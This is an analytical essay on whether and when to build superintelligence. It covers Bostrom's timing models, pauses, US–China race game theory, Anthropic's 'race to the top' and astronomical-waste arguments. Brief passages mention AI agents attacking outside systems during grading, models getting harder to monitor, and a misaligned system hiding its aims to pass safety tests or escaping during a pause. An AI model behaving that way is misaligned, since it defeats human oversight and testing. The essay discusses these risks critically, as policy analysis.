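People often care less about benefits the further away they are. If they discount each future year by a rate ρ, the threshold becomes (m0 − m1)/(m0 + ρ + k). At 3 per cent a year, it falls from 18.6 to 15.1 per cent, and the best wait in the running example rises from 9.4 to 11.3 years. Discounting makes the centuries that superintelligence might add count for much less, while the danger of dying soon matters almost as much as before. If safety work made no progress, someone with this discount rate would never accept a 50 per cent risk.

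A better life after launch shortens the wait. If it were twice as good as life today, the wait would shrink to 6.7 years at the same discount rate. Bostrom points out that this effect is limited. Even if life after launch were infinitely good, the threshold could not rise above (m0 + ρ)/(m0 + ρ + k), or about 34 per cent here. Once that life is good enough, only the chance of reaching it matters, and a period of safety work improves that chance. When life after launch is much better, discounting can also shorten the wait instead of lengthening it, because impatient people want that life to start sooner.

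Many people would also refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, even though both choices give the same number of years on average. Bostrom models this caution by making each extra year worth less than the one before. At his middle setting, living 35 times as long is worth only about 14 times as much. Adding this to the version with discounting and doubled quality lengthens the wait from 6.7 to 8.4 years, with a 20.6 per cent risk at launch.

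So caution changes the answer by less than two years, but Bostrom tests only fairly mild caution. He takes his settings from health economics, where researchers estimate how people value ordinary lengths of life. Those estimates may not apply to choices between early death and living a thousand years. Somebody who saw little difference between living 200 years and 1,400 would want to wait longer.

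### Moving quickly, then pausing

In the models so far, all safety work is equally productive. Bostrom thinks the most useful period will come just after developers have built AGI and before they deploy it widely. Until AGI exists, researchers can study only weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over. Once it does, they can examine the real system, run it under controlled conditions and use its abilities to help with safety research. He expects a "safety windfall", followed by diminishing returns once researchers have dealt with the easier problems.

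In Bostrom's scenarios, safety work cuts the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year for the first 0.3 years after AGI becomes available and 25 per cent a year for the following year. Progress then slows to 5 or 10 per cent a year for five years and 2 per cent a year after that. If AGI is five years away and the risk, now 50 per cent, falls by 10 per cent a year until then, it will be about 30 per cent when AGI arrives. The best pause then lasts 1.3 years, until the end of the fast progress, and brings the risk down to about 15 per cent.

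The people in charge would do better still if they could also speed up the arrival of AGI. In the same scenario, the ideal plan would be to have AGI immediately and pause for 4.1 years before launching it, still about eleven months ahead of the original schedule. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

Bostrom assumes the rates and offers no measurements to support them. Having the real system might help researchers less than he expects, since OpenAI has found more capable models harder to monitor. His model also places the whole risk of an AI catastrophe at launch, which assumes that developers can keep a finished AGI safely in the laboratory for as long as they like. The swarm of agents that Amodei describes attacked outside systems while a grader was still evaluating its work. If a powerful system can escape during the pause, reaching AGI sooner also brings some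 of the danger forward.

Bostrom also considers a version with testing, in which nobody knows how dangerous the finished system is. Its probability of causing a catastrophe could be any of seven values between 1 and 99 per cent, all equally likely at first. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the developers run a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. A few results are enough to distinguish a 1 per cent risk from a 99 per cent risk, because the safer system is 99 times as likely to pass each test. Telling a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk is much harder, because those systems pass 90 and 80 per cent of the time.

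When developers can test a system before launch, the best policy is to launch early after a run of passes and to keep working after failures. In one scenario in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 per cent. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 per cent. People do better on average in both cases, but only if dangerous systems fail the tests more often than safe ones. Häggström points to growing evidence that AI systems are starting to understand their own situation, which could lead a misaligned system to hide its aims. If such a system could pass every test, its passes would not be evidence that it was safe.

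Bostrom is wary of pauses in practice and lists fourteen ways they could backfire. A pause might, for instance, come too early and discredit later ones, or push development into military programmes. Computing hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively once it ends. A temporary halt might also turn into a permanent ban. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer spends part of its lead on extra precautions. This needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he adds that such leads now amount to a few months at most, which is shorter than many of the pauses his model favours. A government moratorium or an international agreement could last longer, but would also be more likely to last too long.

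Bostrom gives no probabilities for these failures, so listing them cannot show that attempting a pause is worse than not attempting one. He says that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

### The old, the sick and the poor

The best launch date differs from person to person. An 85-year-old who waits ten years will probably die before the launch, while a healthy teenager has time to wait for better odds. An earlier launch also suits people who are poor or miserable, because they have less to lose and more to gain. Bostrom also considers prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is worse off. Since the worst-off tend to gain most from an early launch, giving them priority makes the best launch date earlier. Although people in poor countries are younger on average, they have fewer years left than people in rich countries.

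The argument changes if we judge who is worse off by how much life they have had. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living far beyond that adds little. Young people would then have the most to lose from a failed launch, since old people have already had most of what life offers, and the best launch date would be much later. Bostrom rejects this view. He thinks extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because illness and loneliness so often come with them, and superintelligence might remove both. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

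That is decent evidence that old people want to go on living, but it does not show that they would accept a 20 per cent chance of everyone dying, their grandchildren included. Bostrom's paper leaves out the question of whether the poor would actually receive the new treatments. If a person had only an even chance of getting them, the threshold in the running example would fall slightly, from 18.6 to 18.1 per cent, because a half chance of 1,400 years is still worth a great deal.

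### The earlier models of Binder and Jones

Bostrom's method has precedents. In a 2021 model, Binder weighs the yearly risk that something else destroys humanity against the one-off risk of launching superintelligence. It is best to launch when another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by the same proportion as the background danger lowers it. If that danger is 0.1 per cent a year and safety work removes 10 per cent of the AI risk each year, it is best to wait until the AI risk is about 1 per cent. If we replace the danger to humanity with a 2.5 per cent yearly chance of one's own death, it is best to launch when the AI risk is still about 19 per cent. The mathematics is almost identical, so nearly all of the difference comes from whether we are trying to prevent humanity's extinction or our own deaths.

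In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction is worth taking for faster economic growth. He imagines an AI that makes incomes grow by 10 per cent a year but has a 1 per cent chance of destroying humanity in each year of use. The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money fades. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. If the benefit fades faster, as much of economics assumes, society should stop after about 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent, and should never switch the AI on if the yearly risk is 2 per cent.

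Jones also considers a one-time risk of extinction. If the benefit of extra money fades at the faster rate, growth of 10 per cent a year justifies a risk of at most 4.9 per cent, and even infinite wealth justifies only 7.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit with 10 per cent growth rises to 29 per cent. Jones says longer life and the risk of extinction are "in the same units", so the gain from longer life does not fade as the benefit of money does.

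This supports the central part of Bostrom's case, because longer life does most to justify a large risk. It also suggests that the abundance Altman promises would be a poor reason to risk extinction if it did not come with longer lives. Jones's limit is well below 97 per cent because he assumes a smaller gain in lifespan and discounts the future by about 1 per cent a year. He finds that a planner who adds up everyone's well-being would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent if there were no discounting, the number of births were fixed and lives were twice as long.

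### Future generations and the meaning of a 97 per cent risk

The most common complaint about Bostrom's paper is that it gives no weight to people who might be born later. Even a small concern for them changes the result. If people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy to improve humanity's chance of surviving, they could wait almost twenty years instead of nine in the running example, and the risk at launch would be about 6 per cent instead of 19. Someone who values the far future highly would wait longer still.

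Bostrom replies that he sees the person-affecting view as one element of a more complicated ethics, not as correct all things considered. He thinks it is useful to work out what each element implies, and his earlier papers did this for the impersonal view. He also argues that governments act more as if they cared about their current citizens than as if they cared equally about everyone who might ever live.

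He is probably right about governments, but they have more than these two options. A government can put its living citizens first and still think that human extinction would be much worse than the same number of ordinary deaths. Häggström also accuses Bostrom of leaving himself a way to disown his conclusions, by saying that he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom states the assumption near the beginning of the paper and again in his conclusion, but a reader who remembers only the comparison with surgery could easily miss it.

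A related objection concerns the catastrophe probability, which Bostrom notes can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simplest model therefore gives the same score to a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies and to a launch that is certain to kill 97 per cent of people and give the rest 1,400 years of life. Almost everyone would find the second outcome monstrous, but it leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild, so anyone who cares at all about the future has a reason to think the first gamble even worse. Jones raises the same problem with his own model and says that treating the two risks differently could lead to more cautious limits.

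Bostrom answers that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technological progress to continue, even if the numbers match. He adds that the certain death of some people creates an extreme inequality between victims and survivors, while a shared gamble does not. Inequality is a fair reason to dislike the second deal. The distinction between killing and allowing is a weaker reply, because a company that launches a system with a known chance of killing everyone is doing more than letting progress happen. Neither reply addresses the risk in the first deal that no one survives.

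### Earlier generations and other things people want

The same reasoning would have applied to people in the past. If a medieval population with an average of 30 years left to live had found a gamble that would either give everyone 1,400 years of life or kill them all immediately, then under the simplest model, the gamble would have been worth taking at any chance of success above about 2 per cent. If many generations had taken such gambles, humanity would almost certainly have died out long ago, and nobody alive today would exist. A strict person-affecting view would not have counted our absence as a loss.

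Bostrom again replies that this view is only one part of ethics, and that real political decisions often rest on even narrower concerns. One could add that earlier generations never faced the choice because they had no believable route to such long lives. But most people will feel that taking the gamble would have been wrong, and this does not explain why.

People may also want things that have little to do with their own lifespan, such as for their children to flourish, for the world to continue, or for society to remain one they understand. Bostrom suggests that concern for relatives roughly cancels out, since a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. When critics pressed him, he agreed that people have wider preferences too. He suggested that AI could help people understand their world, and said that the wish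 for humanity to continue belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk.

Love between old and young relatives cancels out, but the wish for humanity to continue has no obvious opposing wish to offset it. Living people have that wish, so even an analysis limited to them could include it. Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Defenders of the paper reply that people's behaviour shows much more concern for their living families than for distant descendants, and point to falling birth rates. But people can have fewer children themselves and still want others to have them.

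The models also allow only two outcomes, death for everyone or a long and good life. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, which would make a higher chance of misalignment tolerable. People might also survive under the permanent domination of an AI, or of whoever controlled it, which some would consider worse than death. His quality weights are always positive, so no outcome in his models can be worse than dying.

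### Longer lives without superintelligence

The argument depends on people continuing to die at roughly the present rate until the launch. If ordinary medicine brought the death rate down to the level Bostrom expects from superintelligence, the numerator of (m0 − m1)/(m0 + k) would be zero. Waiting a little longer would then always be better, as long as safety work kept making progress.

Bostrom accepts much of this. If we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait fifty years, because about as many people would die in that time as die in nine and a half years now. In his fuller models, people still have a reason to go ahead eventually, because they discount the future and life would be better after launch. If AGI were available today with a 50 per cent risk, the fall in death rates would lengthen the best pause from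 1.3 to 6.3 years in one scenario, and to 14.9 years if people also discounted the future at half the rate.

Critics object that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he tries many rates of safety progress. He replies that research on ageing has advanced slowly so far. He thinks AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, and sees this as another reason to delay any pause as long as possible. He also thinks that preserving people at very low temperatures until medicine can revive them might work, but hardly anyone signs up for it.

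His reply supports building AI that is good at medical research, but it weakens the case for going on to build superintelligence. If the AI that Amodei describes could cure most major diseases within ten years, it would save many of the people whose deaths are the reason given for not delaying superintelligence. Bostrom doubts that AI systems close to AGI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. The same obstacles would slow treatments designed by a superintelligence, yet in his models the death rate falls on the day the superintelligence is launched.

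## The case from rivalry: someone will build it anyway

Bostrom's models assume a single decision-maker who chooses when to launch superintelligence. In reality, several companies and at least two governments might make that choice, and if one of them waits, someone less careful might launch it instead. Many people who build AI give this as their reason for continuing, even when they take the danger seriously.

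The argument usually combines three claims: superintelligence is technically inevitable; a hostile state, normally China, will build it if democracies do not; and a careful company at the frontier can improve how the whole industry builds it. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who thinks China has no interest in superintelligence could still expect an American rival to build it, and someone who thinks a worldwide ban is possible could still want a careful company in the lead until governments agree on one.

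### Inevitability

Amodei makes the best-known statement of the technical claim in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026. He calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is so simple that powerful AI almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power, and that humanity probably made it inevitable by inventing the transistor. He writes that "if one company does not build it, others will do so nearly as fast", and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going. He sees no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

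The claim that someone will build superintelligence anyway justifies building it now only if abstaining would barely delay it. Superintelligence might be bound to come sometime this century and still come thirty years later if the leading companies stopped. In Bostrom's example, nine years of safety work reduced the risk from 50 to 19 per cent, so a delay of that length would be worth a lot. It is plausible that one company with several close competitors would cause almost no delay by stopping. This is much less plausible if all the companies in a country stopped, or all the countries that can make advanced chips.

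Amodei's own proposals count against the strong version of this argument. He calls chips and chipmaking tools "the single greatest bottleneck to powerful AI", and he wants democracies to stop selling them to China, which he thinks would hold China back for a few years. If a chip shortage can delay powerful AI for years, powerful AI does not emerge by itself. It requires chip factories that very few countries know how to build, and a government that can keep chips from a foreign rival could also ration them at home. Control through chips may get harder with time. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run, and they cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries.

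The rest of the argument is a political forecast that governments and companies will not agree to stop. Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because technology follows money and regulation changes what makes money. Political forecasts can also go out of date quickly. Eight months after calling a substantial slowdown untenable, Amodei was asking for one. The heads of OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google DeepMind endorsed his plan within 48 hours, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. President Donald Trump, however, called the fear of AI a "hoax". Amodei's January forecast may still come true, but if it does, it will be because powerful people refused to slow down, and the technology itself will have had little to do with it.

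Making such a forecast can also help it come true. If engineers believe that refusing to work on superintelligence is pointless, more of them will work on it. Investors who expect somebody to build it will want to own part of the company that does, and legislators will not spend years on a ban they think must fail. Rival governments will then see this activity as proof that they are in a race. Amodei describes the belief that AI will inevitably destroy us as "self-fulfilling". A commenter in *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, a discussion on LessWrong, asks why he does not say the same about pessimism about the chances of a slowdown.

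The pessimism may still be right. If the rivals would have raced anyway, predicting a race changes little. So the rivals' aims matter, and most versions of the argument are about one rival in particular.

### The fear of a Chinese lead

Amodei's main worry is that the Chinese Communist Party could use powerful AI to build a dictatorship that nobody can overthrow. China is second to the United States in AI, has an autocratic government and already uses AI for surveillance, including in its repression of the Uyghurs. Autocrats now depend on people who sometimes refuse to carry out orders, but AI systems might always obey. A state with such AI could also attack countries without it, which he compares to a war between humans and mice. And since AI helps to build better AI, the leading country might keep pulling further ahead. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that not building the technology either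 deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". In an interview with ChinaTalk, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

American officials have made the argument more bluntly. Trump declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China led in AI, "nothing else would matter". In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI.

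Rivalry with China is a reason for the United States to build superintelligence only if several things are true. China has to want it enough to continue alone, and be able to build it fairly soon. A Chinese lead has to give China real power over other countries. And an American superintelligence has to remain under American control, because if nobody can control such a system, it hardly matters which country built it.

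Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than demonstrates it. He asks which capabilities China would lead in, by how much and for how long. A slightly better model does not obviously give a country military dominance while factories, energy, minerals and alliances still matter. And if AI became so powerful that none of those mattered, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. Amodei's argument depends on a middle range, in which AI is strong enough to win wars but still obeys its owners. Such a range may exist, but nobody knows how wide it is or how long a fast-improving system would stay in it.

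*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that autocracy describes how a country treats its own people, and that we should judge its threat to others by whether it is aggressive. Amodei himself says that the Chinese people are the ones most likely to suffer from AI-enabled repression. The distinction is fair, but a country's past behaviour abroad is only weak evidence, because China has always faced rivals that could hit back. We don't know how it would act if it had none. The same is true of the United States, and Amodei's list of who might abuse AI to seize power puts the Chinese Communist Party first, democracies second and AI companies fourth.

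It is also unclear how much Amodei's position depends on China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" and gives two reasons besides China. He says that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. If he would not, China is not his deciding reason. Mowshowitz also believes that America's lead is larger than Amodei suggests and that the risk of China overtaking a paused America is manageable.

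### A game between two states

The claim that no state can risk stopping sounds like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would rather stop together than both race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* tests this with a simple mathematical model. Two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, but readers can check the mathematics for themselves.

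The players are two states, a Frontrunner and a Laggard, and each chooses once between racing and pausing. In the model, a state that pauses takes every precaution, so its superintelligence is certain to be safe if it wins. If a state that raced wins, its system has a 15 per cent chance of escaping control and ruining both countries. Roussel and colleagues base that figure loosely on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also improves a state's chance of beating a rival that pauses.

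A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs both sides C. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If W is 1, the winner takes everything, and if W is 0, the loser does just as well. Let p be a state's chance of winning, s its own safety level and r its rival's, where safety is 1 for a state that pauses and 0.85 for one that races. The state's expected payoff is then

p × [s − (1 − s)C] + (1 − p) × [r(1 − W) − (1 − r)C].

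If two equal states make the same choice, each has a 50 per cent chance of winning. A state that races alone multiplies its odds by e^(0.15/σ). The paper presents σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formula it controls how much a lead in speed or capability helps. A lower σ makes a lead more decisive.

In an example with two equal states, W is 1, σ is 0.2 and C is 1.5, so a catastrophe is one and a half times as bad as a safe win is good. Racing alone raises a state's chance of winning to 68 per cent. A win by a state that raced has an expected value of 0.85 − 0.15 × 1.5, or 0.625, so racing alone has an expected payoff of 0.424. The table gives the payoffs for all four combinations.

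| A state's choice | Its payoff if the rival pauses | Its payoff if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.500 | 0.168 |
| Race | 0.424 | 0.200 |

Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better here by matching its rival, whether the rival pauses or races. Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears being the only one to stop. Roussel and colleagues call this Trust. With these numbers, a government should pause if it thinks there is more than about a 30 per cent chance that its rival will do the same. A confident prediction that the rival will race therefore makes racing rational, and the rival can reason in the same way.

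The result depends heavily on how bad a catastrophe would be (C). In this example, whatever the rival does, racing is the better choice if C is below 0.76 and pausing is better if C is above 2.16. A government that regarded human extinction as even three times as bad as winning was good would therefore do better to pause, even if it didn't trust its rival to do the same.

The result also depends on the other inputs. If C stays at 1.5 but the winner's advantage falls from 1 to 0.7, each state should pause regardless of what the other does. If the advantage stays at 1 and σ falls to 0.1, so that a lead counts for more, each should race. This is why officials' rhetoric matters. As The New Indian Express points out, Trump and Bessent have described the winner's advantage as being at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

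The model gives a different result when the states are unequal. Suppose W, σ and C have their original values, but the Frontrunner would win 80 per cent of the time if both states made the same choice. The Frontrunner should then pause whatever the Laggard does, because it will probably win anyway and has more to lose from a catastrophe. The Laggard should race, since a gamble is its best hope. The paper calls this outcome Subversion. The chance of catastrophe is about 5 per cent, compared with 15 per cent if both race. So if America is well ahead, the model implies that it has less reason to race than it would have against an equal rival.

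The New Indian Express places Amodei's strategy in this situation and objects that the Laggard stops only when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when it runs short of chips. The formulas support this objection, because a wider gap makes the Laggard harder to persuade to stop, but it also makes the Laggard less likely to win. If the Frontrunner's chance of winning rises from 80 to 95 per cent, the risk of catastrophe falls from about 5 to 1.5 per cent, even though the Laggard is still racing. Export controls can therefore reduce the danger in this model, provided that the leader uses its lead to be more careful.

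In this simplified model, somebody always builds superintelligence, even if both states pause, and a pause always makes the result perfectly safe. Its results therefore apply only to a temporary halt that works, not to a permanent ban or a pause that solves nothing. Both states choose once, and neither has to verify what the other is doing. The paper predicts that more players would make a joint pause harder, and notes that elections push politicians towards short-term choices. It also argues that governments increasingly recognise the harm that losing control would cause, and cites the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, in which 28 countries expressed concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Since then, a president who calls the fear a hoax has taken office in the leading AI power. Governments act on the danger as they perceive it, so the same model can favour a pause under one administration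 and a race under the next.

### What a race could cost

Rendall and colleagues argue that racing to superintelligence would expose the United States to three dangers. The most obvious is that it might lose.

An AI race might also start a war. It would speed up the automation of weapons and leave leaders less time to think in a crisis, and weaker nuclear states might be tempted to let machines make launch decisions. AI capabilities are harder to measure than numbers of planes or missiles, so two governments could each believe they would win. A state might also attack because it fears falling permanently behind, for instance if it thinks its rival's AI will soon be able to find its nuclear submarines. Most of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, which is already a possible cause of war between the United States and China.

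Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that such a war would happen. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, and it is hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear power over software that looks harmless. The risk would be greatest if one side could see that the other's AI was rapidly improving itself.

The third danger is loss of control. A race leaves less time for safety research, makes it harder for the two countries to work together on it and rewards whoever drops precautions first. If several developers disagree about what is safe, the least cautious one sets the level of risk for all of them, so control can be lost even if the others are careful.

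Some people see the same danger as a reason to race. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that a comfortable American lead could allow time for extra safety work at the critical moment, and that the United States could then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that this assumes China would not attack first and would then give way or be defeated without unacceptable harm. It also assumes the American government would want to use its lead for safety, and they find little sign that the Trump administration does. Their reply is strong against a plan that depends on one government's goodwill, but weaker against the more modest claim that some lead is better than none for anyone who wants to be careful.

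### What China seems to want

Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public, because they do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the race for nuclear weapons. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who says that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry. American policy does not look like an all-out race either, since the government has allowed Nvidia to ship some of its powerful H200 chips to China.

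Alibaba's chief executive, however, has declared superintelligence to be the company's goal, and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, cited his announcement as proof that a one-sided moratorium would hand China an enormous advantage. But a company's goal is not government policy, and this is as true of Alibaba as of OpenAI. A government could also keep a military programme secret, so the lack of public signs of one is only slightly reassuring.

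China has not welcomed American calls for restraint either. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development and preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony". The proposal also asks America to tighten its chip controls, so the newspaper's distrust of it doesn't show how Beijing would respond to an offer that bound both sides equally.

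The two governments have cooperated a little. In September 2026 the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a move Amodei praised. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump then rejected such calls, despite progress at his summit with Xi Jinping. The claim that China would never agree to stop therefore remains largely untested.

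Even if China is not racing now, Rendall and colleagues warn that Beijing may feel compelled to start if it becomes convinced that America is trying to dominate it through AI. In that case, using Chinese competition to justify building superintelligence would have helped cause that competition.

### Earlier cases of restraint

States have limited dangerous technologies before, mostly where they could check on each other. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. It allowed underground tests, which they could not detect that way. Amodei's model for a speed limit on self-improving AI is SALT, the talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cap their missiles. The New Indian Express objects that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre looks the same from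 outside whether its AI is training a successor or answering routine questions.

A ban without good checks can be broken in secret, as happened with biological weapons. The 1972 convention banned them completely but set up no inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge weapons programme for years. The temptation to cheat would be even greater with superintelligence, because it could also bring cures and wealth.

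A country that secretly builds a superintelligence without proper precautions may be the first to lose control of it, a danger it would not expect from a bomb. If its leaders understand this risk, they have a selfish reason not to cheat and a reason to help their rivals be careful. During the Cold War the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, and Rendall and colleagues propose sharing alignment methods in the same spirit. As long as superintelligence needs a great deal of hardware, inspectors could also check for cheating by counting chips and large data centres, even if they could not see what the computers were doing.

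### The race to the top

The remaining argument applies even if nobody is hostile. Amodei and his co-founders left OpenAI to start Anthropic. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series Dario Amodei Anthropic*, he recalled their view that if AI was going to matter so much, "we really needed to do a good job of building it". He now calls the strategy a "race to the top". Anthropic publishes its safety methods so that others can use them, and it tries to show that careful companies can succeed, so that competition pushes rivals to match it. He says this does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

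One of Amodei's examples is recruitment. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. A public example came in September 2026, when Anthropic promised outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Altman soon announced that OpenAI would let evaluators in too.

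The strategy reduces risk only if the practices that spread from the careful company lower the risk by more than any extra speed it adds raises it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that superintelligence would carry a 20 per cent risk if launched today, and that each year of safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk. A company that brings the launch forward from next year to today then raises the risk from 18 to 20 per cent. Its example would have to lower the risk by the same two percentage points to break even, and nobody has measured the effect of either the example or the added speed.

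Amodei writes that the race to the top works best for a company in the lead, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Anthropic is well ahead. Alberto names it and OpenAI as the two companies that dominate the frontier, and Karpf argues that it was winning the race by September 2026. In January Amodei wrote that AI was already doing much of Anthropic's coding and substantially speeding up work on its next models. We can't know how fast OpenAI would have moved without Anthropic, and it might have been nearly as fast. But a second strong competitor normally makes the first one move faster, and AI is probably no exception.

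Mowshowitz's main criticism is that Anthropic is racing towards superintelligence in order to lead the race to the top, and so draws its rivals into both races. He thinks this isn't worth it, because even Anthropic's precautions are "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence, and a company can set a good example from second place. Amodei agrees that setting an example still works from behind, though less powerfully. Mowshowitz did say in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that the January essay slightly improved his opinion of Anthropic.

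Amodei answers by pointing to the company's record, writing that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz says that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes does not, and is sometimes forced by circumstances. In one of Amodei's own examples, people warned him that supporting AI regulation against the government's wishes would hurt the company, but its valuation rose more than sixfold in the year it did so. That fits his theory that responsible behaviour can be good for business, but it doesn't show what Anthropic does when there is no commercial benefit. The promise to evaluators is a better test because full access puts trade secrets at risk, and Mowshowitz reports that the companies have so far given evaluators less than they promised.

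Rivals will readily copy a precaution that is cheap or helps them recruit, but competition gives them little reason to copy an expensive one, such as holding back a profitable model for a year. Amodei accepts that competition is not enough and wants laws as well. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz says he sees no explanation of how it would find that out. The promise is also hard to reconcile with the argument from rivalry. If others will build superintelligence whatever Anthropic does, the company would have the same reason to continue after reaching that conclusion as it has now.

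## The case from the far future and from AI successors

The arguments from benefits, mortality and rivalry are mostly about people alive now. Two others depend on the enormous number of minds that could exist later. One is that superintelligence could protect humanity from other existential risks (risks of extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to its future) and then make a vast future in space possible. The other, called the successor view, is that AI replacing humanity as the leading form of life could be good.

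Both arguments usually start from the impersonal view, which counts possible future people as well as the living. By that standard, losing everyone who might have come later could be far worse than the deaths of the eight billion people alive today.

### Astronomical waste

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying space settlement. He took the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, to contain about 10^13 stars. He assumed that a computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations a second and that simulating a human mind takes about 10^17 operations a second. That allows 10^25 minds per star, or 10^38 in the whole supercluster. If each life lasts about a century, every century of delay loses 10^38 potential lives, or roughly 10^29 a second. Counting only biological humans, with ten billion around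 each star, he still estimated a loss of more than ten trillion potential lives a second.

Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though these numbers seem to favour haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. If a settled future would last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1 per cent of it. That equals the average loss from a one percentage point rise in the chance that this future never happens. Cutting existential risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than ten million years. By the same arithmetic, waiting fifty years is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one chance in 20 million.

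Many writers now also use "astronomical waste" for the loss from extinction, which hides this contrast. The EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* suggests calling that loss "astronomical stakes" and keeping Bostrom's phrase for the loss from delay. Someone who cares mainly about the far future has a strong reason to want advanced technology eventually, but almost no reason to hurry. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) makes the same point about people who want AI to spread through the cosmos. By slowing down, they would lose at most a few galaxies a year, which is negligible compared with the chance that rushing would ruin the whole future.

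Bostrom's result depends on adding up everyone's well-being and giving later lives about the same weight as earlier ones. He thinks it would survive some discounting of the future, but a constant discount rate would justify far less delay. At 1 per cent a year, removing one percentage point of risk would be worth only about one year of delay. Even without discounting, the trade is hard to accept when we count the deaths. At today's rate, about three billion people would die during a fifty-year wait. Even if superintelligence could have saved them, Bostrom's reasoning would favour waiting as long as it reduced the risk by slightly more than one chance in 20 million.

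Bostrom already noted in 2003 that the person-affecting view puts more weight on speed, the idea behind his 2026 timing model.

### Protection from other dangers

Delay could matter a great deal even on the impersonal view, because something else might destroy humanity first. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, found five speakers who made a version of this case. They argued that AI is more likely to save humanity than to destroy it, because humanity faces threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change, and AI could help with problems beyond human ability. Some speakers also hoped that machines would carry life from Earth into space, or leave human knowledge and DNA there as a time capsule.

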